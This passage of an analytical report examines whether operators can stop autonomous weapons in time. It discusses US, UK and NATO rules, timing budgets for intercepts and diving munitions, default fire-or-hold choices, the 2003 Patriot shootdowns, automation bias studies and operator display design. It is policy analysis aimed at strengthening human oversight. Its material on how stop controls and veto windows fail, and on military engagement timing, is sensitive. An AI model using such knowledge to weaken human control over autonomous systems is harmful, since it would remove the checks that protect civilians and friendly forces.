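Congress could put similar requirements into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. It approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

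The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it some content. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises it, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervention or termination;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
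- keep records of target selection data and logic.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository for incidents. Its biggest change for stopping attacks is the requirement that an operator be able to intervene in or terminate them. The directive uses that ability to define one category of autonomous weapon, and the draft would require it for the rest. The records could help investigators establish whether an operator had a real chance to stop an attack. The directive already requires technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't specify what a weapon must record.

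According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the measure would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology unless it incorporates appropriate levels of human judgement. The draft permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions, so "ban" in the headline is too strong. The Arms Control Association also notes that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

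The draft's effect depends on its qualifiers. According to the Arms Control Association, it mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but it also takes substantial portions from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate version of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), requires its design features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision, intervention and fail-safe mechanisms only "when appropriate given system design". A company that leaves out a data link could then argue that the weapon's design makes intervention inappropriate. If the final law has the same qualifiers, it may add little for the weapons that are hardest to stop.

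Kelly's bill also defines ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. As with the "and/or" in the UN text, the conjunction matters, because "or" could allow a system that an operator can watch but not stop.

The fail-safe clause in Kelly's bill calls for manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. This works for a ship's gun, whose crew can take over at the console, but much less well for a distant drone, because the interference that confuses the drone may also cut off its operator. Such a drone needs a safe default action that does not depend on anyone taking control.

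The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 14 July, a Senate vote to move towards considering the committee's version failed 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On 22 July, the House passed its own bill, which separately requires updates to autonomous weapons policy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. The House also released a version that day, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

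It is unclear whether the Senate committee's rules on stopping survived the negotiations. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), introduced in the record as the June bill, lists section 1653 as "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Both the section number and the wording may differ in the final act, so any citation should be checked against it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Defensive weapons like these can often skip senior review under the directive, so the standards would be a good place to set a maximum stopping time.

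### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

America's allies have adopted broader principles. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include one on governability that closely resembles the American version. It calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when it behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, contains a similar safeguard. Both texts focus on unintended behaviour, as the American principle does, and give deactivation as an example of a possible response.

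Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or operating limits that people set beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy therefore does not rule out a weapon that nobody can abort after launch.

None of these texts names the post that must hold the power to stop an attack. Only the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes close to setting a deadline, because it refers to the operator stopping the weapon before unacceptable damage occurs. NATO and the Political Declaration rely on testing and assurance throughout a system's life, and Britain wants systems to be demonstrably reliable, but none of them specifically requires a measured stopping time. A coalition commander therefore cannot assume that an ally's weapon has a usable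 abort function just because the ally has endorsed these principles.

### Questions for engineers and commanders

| Clause | Question for engineers | Question for commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement (directive, 1.2.a) | Which decisions can an operator still change after launch? | How much judgement does this mission need, and from whom? |
| End the engagement or obtain input (1.2.a(1)(b)) | How does the weapon detect that it has passed a limit, and how long does it wait for an answer? | What limits of time and area apply to this mission? |
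| Deactivation procedures (1.2.a(3)) | Can an operator stop one engagement without shutting down the whole system? | Who may use the procedure without asking permission? |
| Governable AI (1.2.f(5)) | Does the stop function also work when the weapon is behaving as designed? | Which changes on the ground should lead to a stop order? |
| Operator-supervised weapon (glossary) | How long does a stop take when communications are poor? | How much damage would be unacceptable here? |
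| Exemptions from senior review (1.2.d) | Where is the evidence that a supervisor can act in time? | Does the planned use still fit the exemption? |
| Intervention or termination (Senate committee's draft) | If the weapon has no data link, was one really impracticable? | Is the mission short and contained enough for a weapon that nobody can recall? |

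## Working out whether there is time to intervene

The rules don't specify a stopping time, so whoever fields an autonomous weapon has to work it out. A stop works only if there is time to notice a problem, judge it, give the order, transmit it and have the weapon respond before the harm is done.

The point of no return depends on how long an abort order takes to reach the weapon and how long the weapon then takes to respond. If the order takes two seconds to arrive and the weapon needs three to turn away, the point of no return is five seconds before impact. The operator has to notice the problem, decide whether to abort and press the button before then. If nobody can recall the weapon after launch, the operator has to do all this before launch.

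The time available to intervene runs from when an action becomes observable to when it becomes irreversible. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses this measure in its proposed score for human control over cyber weapons, and it works for physical weapons too. However, time is only one of five parts of the paper's weighted score, alongside others such as the ability to audit decisions afterwards. If the parts are simply added together, good record-keeping could compensate for having no time to intervene. Anyone judging a veto should probably treat time as a pass-or-fail test.

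The time budget should also use long but plausible estimates. If judgement takes six seconds on average and the budget allows exactly six, the operator will be late roughly half the time.

### An incoming missile

The speeds, distances and delays in these examples are illustrative unless sourced. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, the missile arrives in about 89 seconds at 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

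The crew cannot use all of that time, because the interceptor has to reach the missile at a safe distance from the ship. Suppose it averages 700 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 km away, which takes about seven seconds. Suppose also that the system needs five seconds to confirm what it has detected.

| Seconds after detection | Missile at 280 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
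| Missile reaches the ship | 89 | 28 |
| Missile is 5 km away | 71 | 22 |
| Latest useful launch | 64 | 15 |
| Time left for a person, after confirmation | 59 | 10 |

Singapore has objected at the UN that air defence leaves no time for meaningful thought. That objection is fair for the fast missile but much weaker for the slow one.

The crew get these seconds only if the system waits before firing. A system that fires as soon as it has confirmed the missile leaves almost no veto window, even against the slow one. But a longer veto window may mean fewer chances to hit the missile, because an early shot that misses leaves time for another.

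American crews in the Red Sea have had similarly little time. In early 2024 Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that his ship could detect the Houthis' ballistic missiles one to two minutes out. He then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. That is at most a quarter of the warning time, and possibly less than a tenth. Those seconds also had to cover the choice of weapon, since crews decide both whether to engage and with what, according to CBS News's written account of the broadcast.

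Smith's account shows that a trained captain can make this decision in seconds when the crew expects the threat. It is weaker evidence that he could spot a rare mistake as quickly, such as a wrong label on a friendly aircraft.

Some engagements leave even less time. The day before the journalists' visit, another American destroyer used its close-in gun to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. If that missile flew at 280 metres per second, it was less than six seconds from the ship. A person can usefully decide in advance whether to switch on such a gun, but can hardly judge each target once the gun starts firing.

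### A diving munition

Suppose a loitering munition dives 1,000 metres at 60 metres per second, which takes about 17 seconds. The link delay is three seconds, half for the video to reach the operator and half for the order to travel back. The operator needs six seconds to judge what they see and press the abort button, and the munition needs three to divert, so an abort takes 12 seconds in total.

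The operator can therefore call off the attack if someone walks into view during the first five seconds of the dive, but not during the last 12. When those 12 seconds begin, the munition is still 720 metres from its target, and the operator's screen may make it look as if there is plenty of time.

Slowing the dive to 40 metres per second makes it last 25 seconds. The period in which someone can appear and still be spared grows from five seconds to 13, but anyone who appears in the last 12 seconds still cannot be. Only a faster link, a quicker decision or a more agile munition shortens those 12 seconds. If the operator also has to spend eight seconds asking a superior, the time needed rises to 20 seconds. That is longer than the original dive, so nobody who appears after that dive starts can be spared.

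In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Devitt (2021) considers a child who walks into a targeted building after the weapon is launched. She writes that for most of history, people have treated such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired did the best they could with what they knew. She then asks whether a weapon should abort by itself when it gets new information, and suggests that preventing the harm seems just.

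An automatic abort avoids the delays added by the communications link and the operator. If the munition's software needed one second to recognise a person, the period in which it is too late to spare anyone would fall from 12 seconds to four. The software might well fail to detect the child. But a false alarm would usually mean only a wasted munition and a missed target, so it is easier to trust a machine to stop an attack than to start one.

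### More targets than anyone can review

Both examples have one target and one undistracted operator. Suppose instead that the operator has 40 seconds to decide on eight tracks, the radar's records of moving objects, and that each takes 12 seconds to review. The operator finishes three and has just started the fourth when time runs out, leaving five without a full review.

A longer raid at the same rate would not let the operator catch up, because a new track would arrive every five seconds. Two operators could review six of the eight tracks, and three could review them all, provided they did not duplicate each other's work. One operator could review all eight only by spending five seconds on each, less than half the time the task needs.

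The order in which a display lists objects also affects which ones the operator has time to check. If the most threatening come first, the operator is directed to those that are most obviously missiles, and the doubtful ones are left to the default action. For a veto, listing the doubtful objects first would usually be better, after allowing for any with a very short deadline. However, the software can rank objects only by the uncertainty it has calculated, so one that it has misidentified with high confidence will still be at the bottom of the list.

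The number of weapons in an attack is a poor guide to how hard review will be. Two American destroyers defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile in the Gulf of Aden over 30 November and 1 December 2024, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. Seven weapons could overwhelm the operator in the example if they arrived together, but might not if they were spread over a night. The military news site Task & Purpose describes the Houthis firing twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours. If evenly spaced, those would have come about 43 minutes apart.

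Haste can have causes other than the enemy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) refers to documented cases in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, longer than the 12 seconds in the example. They used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic and didn't examine how the system had classified the target. The paper partly blames institutions that reward speed over verification. In September 2026, witnesses before Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Extra time helps only if operators have enough information to check the target and are allowed to take that time.

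### Choosing the default action

The default action decides what happens to the five unreviewed tracks. One way to choose between firing and holding is to compare their expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the target is protected, for example because it is an airliner. Firing by default has the lower expected cost only if:

*p* × (cost of a wrongful strike) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of a missed attack)

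If a wrongful strike is as bad as a missed attack, *p* has to be under one in two. If it is five times as bad, *p* has to be under one in six, and if it is 50 times as bad, under about 2%. The ratio may be fairly low for a ship, because its crew may die if a missile gets through. It is likely to be high for a drone that hunts trucks, because the drone can often find the same truck again the next day, so the drone should normally hold.

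The formula is useful because someone has to write the assumptions down, but it leaves out a lot.

Nobody knows *p* for a particular track, and the software's confidence is a poor substitute. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor is 95% confident that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the object fits the model, so we can't conclude from it that *p* is 5%. The model may have misclassified cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck, or may be misclassifying every vehicle in fog.

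The formula also assumes that every missed attack does its full damage. If a close-in gun would stop 60% of the missiles that the ship's interceptors let through, the expected cost of holding fire falls by 60%. At the original ratio of 5 to 1, the threshold for *p* then drops from one in six to about 7%. A force with several layers of defence can therefore afford more hesitation in the outer ones. (The interceptor's own chance of missing makes no difference, because it reduces both sides equally.)

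Errors can also come in groups. If the software misidentifies one friendly aircraft because of its shape, it may misidentify the whole squadron. The average harm per track would reflect little of that risk. Besides firing or holding fire, a ship can change course, send a radio warning, or delay firing until the last useful launch time.

Finally, the formula treats the deaths of people outside the conflict as a loss that a commander can trade against military losses. The law of war allows a commander to weigh incidental harm when attacking a lawful target, but it forbids directing an attack at civilians, however much the attacker would gain. A low *p* therefore does not by itself make it legal to fire. Another problem is that the people who estimate the losses usually belong to the force that would suffer from a missed attack, and are never aboard the airliner. For these reasons, the formula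 is better for ruling out a fire-by-default setting than for justifying one.

### Limits set in advance

Where there is too little time to decide during an engagement, commanders can make some decisions earlier by limiting the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks.

Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack lowers *p*. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a weapon is much less likely to hit something protected if it attacks only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target but return to civilian use before the strike. A tank is far less likely to switch to civilian use, although its crew can still surrender.

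Limits on area and duration reduce how much can change after launch. A cap of two attacks limits the wrongful strikes from five unreviewed tracks to two. Like holding fire, though, the cap can let real missiles through, because three of the five tracks may be real and the system could attack only two of them.

States have accepted for some time that autonomous weapons should be limited, but they disagree about how strict the limits should be. The UN expert group's 2023 report called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Paragraph 7E of the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". By August 2026 the restriction on targets was gone, and the ICRC asked states to restore a clause limiting the weapons to military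 objectives by nature.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that when users activate an autonomous weapon, they must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits.

A planner can check whether a weapon's limits are tight enough by listing everything that might match the target profile while the weapon is active. The list may be short enough to examine if the weapon is active for 20 minutes over a stretch of sea without shipping lanes. If the list is too long or too uncertain to finish, the limits are too loose.

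Crews can sometimes make advance decisions minutes before an attack rather than days before. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the American carrier group in the Red Sea, told *60 Minutes* that his force would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and then face a missile attack five or ten minutes later. Five minutes is at least 20 times as long as the 9 to 15 seconds a captain has. A crew could use that time to check civilian flights, narrow the sector that the system covers and choose the default action.

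### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes writing such decisions into an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system while people cannot intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission at a speed people can follow. They would slow down an exchange that lasts seconds, and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts weeks because attention fades when almost nothing happens. The team would then use the rehearsals to decide what the system may and may not do.

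Devitt lists nine kinds of content: the system's capabilities, the operating conditions, the authorised missions, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, lines of responsibility, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and records. None of them is specifically about the default action or about what cancels the permission, although both could fit under missions or safety. For a veto they deserve their own entries. An invented directive for a group of munitions that hunt radar vehicles might include:

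| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Targets | Air-defence radars that are transmitting |
| Area | A box of 4 by 6 km with no road open to civilians |
| Duration | 25 minutes; the directive lapses if the launch is more than two hours late |
| Number of attacks | Three across the whole group |
| Default action | Hold, then leave the area |
| What cancels permission | A report of civilians in the box, or a munition that is unsure of its position |

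An operator can cancel permission in response to a report only if the link to the munitions is working. If the munitions might lose that link, planners should assume that no such report will reach them, and reduce the area and duration accordingly.

Advance care directives are an imperfect medical precedent. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every situation that might arise. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not revise what was agreed.

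This only partly solves the problem. In medicine, directives often fail because the situation differs from the one the patient imagined, and in war the enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for. A doctor can notice that a directive no longer fits, but a munition out of contact will carry on within its limits. Narrow directives that expire soon seem better supported by the evidence than long ones that try to cover everything.

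Devitt also compares the commander's signature to informed consent. Someone given partial or misleading information about the system has not really made the decision, and so can't properly bear responsibility for it. She argues that where using a weapon is already justified, a directive should record why. She does not present the directive itself as a justification.

### Planning compared with a last-second veto

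Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the limits commanders set "can be more impactful than last-minute interventions" because operators get tired, trust the machine too much and struggle to keep up. These problems can make operators' power to intervene more symbolic than real. The article offers no measurements to support this claim.

Suppose a weapon makes ten attacks on military vehicles and *p* is 4%. On average, it will hit 0.4 protected targets. If half of the errors become visible early enough for a veto and the operator catches half of those, the veto prevents a quarter of the wrongful strikes and reduces the average to 0.3. If the commander instead limits the weapon to tanks and this lowers *p* to 1%, the average for ten attacks falls to 0.1. A veto would have to prevent three-quarters of the wrongful strikes to do as well, but it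 can prevent at most half because the other errors become visible too late.

With these numbers, planning clearly does better, and it needs no radio link. But this result depends on the tank restriction lowering *p*, which it may not do if civilians are sheltering beside the tanks. Planners can also be as careless as operators, for instance by copying the limits from the previous mission. The article concedes that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and it still regards operators as essential.

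In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on planning. They think that "meaningful human control" implies micromanagement and prefer a model based on mission command, in which leaders set out their intent and constraints and subordinates work out the details. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order, and Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "Yes and No" on several of its principles. A lieutenant who finds children in the target building may hold fire because she understands what her commander would want, whereas a munition may attack because the building is inside the permitted area. Machines therefore need tighter limits than people do for the same mission.

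Some sources also support keeping people involved after launch. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) notes growing agreement that people can exercise judgement before deployment, but argues that the kill chain still needs a minimum of human agency. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, want systems that allow human intervention and require human input at specific steps, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

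Requiring input at specific steps is attractive because designers can choose steps where a delay does little harm. The diving munition gives its operator five useful seconds after the dive begins, but it can circle beforehand for as long as its fuel and the target allow. If it has to wait for approval before diving, the operator might have two minutes to study the target. A commander who learns 20 minutes into an hour-long search that refugees have entered the area has up to 40 minutes to call the weapon back. These longer opportunities are the best reason to pay for a data link on a weapon that searches, and comparing planning only with a last-second veto leaves them out.

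## Giving operators what they need to notice and judge an error

An operator with two minutes to study a target will still let a wrong attack go ahead if nothing on the screen, on the radio or in their training gives them a reason to object. In spring 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Kuwait and Iraq, killing three airmen, although the battery crews had the power to stop both attacks.

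*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot air-defence system holds fire until an operator authorises an engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, and the army asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns.

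### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded radio query through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

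The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered that mode either.

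Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system was likely to reclassify it as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A more obedient crew would therefore have made the same mistake.

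According to the British summary, the crew chose to launch, whereas Hawley blames the army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. It is unclear, then, whether this crew consented to the attack or failed to veto it. In either case, the display showed the crew a conclusion but very little information they could use to question it.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted to check a target again before the system could fire. This precaution contributed to the next shootdown, on 2 April.

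According to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

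According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley's account, published 14 years after the event, differs on what the order was. Both accounts agree, however, that people in more than one place shared the same wrong picture. Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident". If the same interference affected both radars, the second report was not an independent check.

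There had been warning signs in one Patriot battery, where operators saw false missile tracks and wondered whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination", according to an embedded reporter quoted in an AI Incident Database article.

An army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command took no disciplinary action. The crews had an abort function, but apparently nobody recognised in time that they needed it.

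### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But they did so among some 41,000 coalition flights, over 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board thought that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted its software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for those conditions. It also blamed IFF, which had already performed badly in exercises, and weak data links that could leave a battery "very much alone". It wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

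The board's figures also show why trust came so easily. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, and an operator who knows only that figure has good reason to believe every alarm. But *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, reports that American units carried out only 11 engagements. The two errors therefore made up 18% of engagements, which is the rate that matters to somebody deciding whether to fire.

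Hawley's team traced the errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for mistakes, which people do badly. The general in charge of air defence described the job to the team's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, a crew has to work out what is happening before it can judge whether the machine is right.

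Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, the army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement, and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

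### A cruiser in the Red Sea, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier and hit one. Nobody died. The captain decided to fire, so this was a failure of human judgement rather than of a veto over an autonomous attack. The same was true in 1988, when another American cruiser shot down the airliner Iran Air 655. The Gettysburg crew's information had some of the same gaps as the Patriot crews' in 2003.

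The strike group's IFF and main data link had been unreliable for weeks, and the group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the ship's combat centre. The new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, and saw the jets as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" indicating that they were friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

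The U.S. Navy blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and too little "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge the decision firmly enough. Its investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, a much harsher verdict than the one on the Tornado's attackers. In both cases, however, the IFF was broken, and a crew treated the missing reply as evidence about the aircraft.

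### Experiments on workload and trust

Laboratory studies can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in war. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) examined how many drones one person can supervise. A simple estimate assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs attention. When they added realistic waiting times to a simulation, the estimate fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation.

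The result for "management by exception", in which the machine carries on unless the supervisor objects, is the most relevant to a veto. This arrangement should reduce the operator's workload, but delays from losing track of the situation still cut estimated capacity by 36%, so an operator rated for ten drones could handle about six. A drone that needs a new route can circle until its operator notices, but a weapon that fires by default will fire if the operator notices too late.

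Trust in AI depends partly on what people know about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this relationship in the context of national security decisions. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task, and the experiment varied whether their help came from a human or an AI and how competent it was said to be. The study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

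This suggests that a short familiarisation course could do more harm than good by turning wary novices into overconfident users. But the result comes from comparing people who already had different backgrounds, so it is weak evidence about what a course would do.

Military evidence is scarcer. In May 2025, researchers ran a similar survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training against automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative" of today's military. Cadets also differ from the public in age, education and career choice, so training may not explain the whole difference.

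None of these experiments reproduces a night shift in which nothing happens for hours and then something seems to be flying at the operator. Planners should therefore not apply their figures directly to staffing, especially the 36%, which comes from one simulation with older technology. Automation bias itself generalizes better than the figures do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find it in Tesla's Autopilot, in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and in army and navy air defence, and conclude that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Better software may even make it worse, because an operator who has not seen a mistake for a year is probably less suspicious than one who sees a mistake every week.

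### What the display has to show

These cases point to five things that an operator needs to see. The entries below are invented, for a track like the Tornado's.

| What to show | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The proposed target | Track 31: 18,000 feet, descending towards the battery. Proposed as an anti-radiation missile |
| The grounds for selecting it | Speed and descent fit the profile; no IFF reply |
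| What the system does not know | One set of IFF codes missing; no link to headquarters. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look the same |
| The time left | System fires in 20 seconds; last useful launch in 45 seconds |
| What the stop control will do | Cancels this engagement only. Launchers stay in automatic mode |

The display should show the target's measurements, such as speed and height, as well as its label, so that the operator can compare them with other information. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for aircraft returning to its base. If the display had drawn the return routes on the map, the operators might have seen at a glance that the target could be a returning aircraft.

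The system should show operators the source of each piece of evidence behind its assessment. Two reports from radars of the same type running the same software deserve less weight than one report from a radar and one from a pilot who can see the object.

**Information the system lacks** is the hardest entry to fill, because software cannot list a possibility that its designers never considered. Equipment faults are much easier to list. A battery can detect missing codes or a downed link, and a ship's crew can mark its IFF as unreliable until somebody repairs it. Such a warning should stay on the screen through a change of shift. With one on the Gettysburg, the new operators could have known that a missing reply meant very little.

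**The time left** should appear as two countdowns if the system fires by default. One runs to the moment the system will fire, which is the deadline for a veto. The other runs to the last moment when a launch would still be useful, so the operator can see whether there is time to wait. In the invented example, the crew could delay the shot by 25 seconds and still defend itself. After launch, the display should count down to the last moment when an abort can still work, rather than to impact.

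The effects of the stop control and the controls around it must be clear before anyone uses them. In 2003, the officer at battalion headquarters either did not know or did not remember that "ready" meant the system would fire automatically. A clumsy label such as "ready: will fire automatically" might have saved Lieutenant White.

### When explanation makes things worse

More information can also reinforce an operator's mistake. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, considers dashboards that show part of an AI's reasoning. These can help with problems of trust and understanding, but they also complicate the operator's task, which can compromise human control.

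A truthful explanation could have misled the crew that shot down the Tornado. If the screen had displayed the grounds for the classification (the expected speed and descent, and no IFF reply), every item would have been correct, and the crew would probably have fired with more confidence. The matching reports before the F/A-18 shootdown did make operators more confident.

A display should therefore show reasons against the proposal as prominently as reasons for it, and show what else could produce the same evidence. It should also be short, because an operator with ten seconds may have time to read one line on why the machine could be wrong, but not a chart of how much each sensor contributed. Designers can test whether a particular explanation helps by giving crews a mixture of right and wrong proposals, with and without the explanation, and counting how many of the wrong ones they stop.

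Missy Cummings, a former navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, doubts that people can be relied on for last-moment control. She argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that time pressure, stress and bias undermine it even when an operator has a live picture from the weapon. One of her examples, which involved no autonomous weapon, is from 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance aircraft knew about the helicopters, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the pilots did not.

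Cummings would rather have people approve targets in advance and require proof that a weapon identifies them better than a human would. Her low opinion of computer vision dates from 2019, but her case against last-moment decisions does not depend on it. Certification can establish how a weapon performs with working equipment, but it would not have caught the Patriot crew's missing codes and radio links, which were problems of one battery during one week of a war. Somebody at the scene has to notice such problems, and the helicopter example is a reason to show what one controller knows on the other's screen.

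### Alerts, pauses, second reviewers and workload caps

People who set up a veto can also reorganise the work. Each option has drawbacks, and the figures here are again illustrative.

A system can alert the operator to doubtful targets, but someone has to set the threshold of doubt that triggers an alert. Suppose the system handles 1,000 tracks a day and mislabels five. A low threshold might flag 200 tracks, including all five errors, so 39 out of every 40 alerts would be false and the operator would soon learn to dismiss them. A higher threshold might flag only 20 tracks but miss two of the errors. Timing alerts to the operator's attention may help. In one drone simulation, researchers used eye tracking to predict when an operator was about to miss a hazard and gave a warning only then. This halved the damage compared with no warnings, but it does not show that such alerts work better than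 ordinary ones.

A forced pause gives the evidence time to change, and would probably have saved the Tornado. But it delays the first shot and may leave no time for a second. Under the earlier time budget, a 15-second pause is feasible against the slow missile but not the fast one. A pause also needs a safe way to end. Putting the launchers on standby in 2003 was a makeshift pause, and when the officer ended it, the system fired without human approval.

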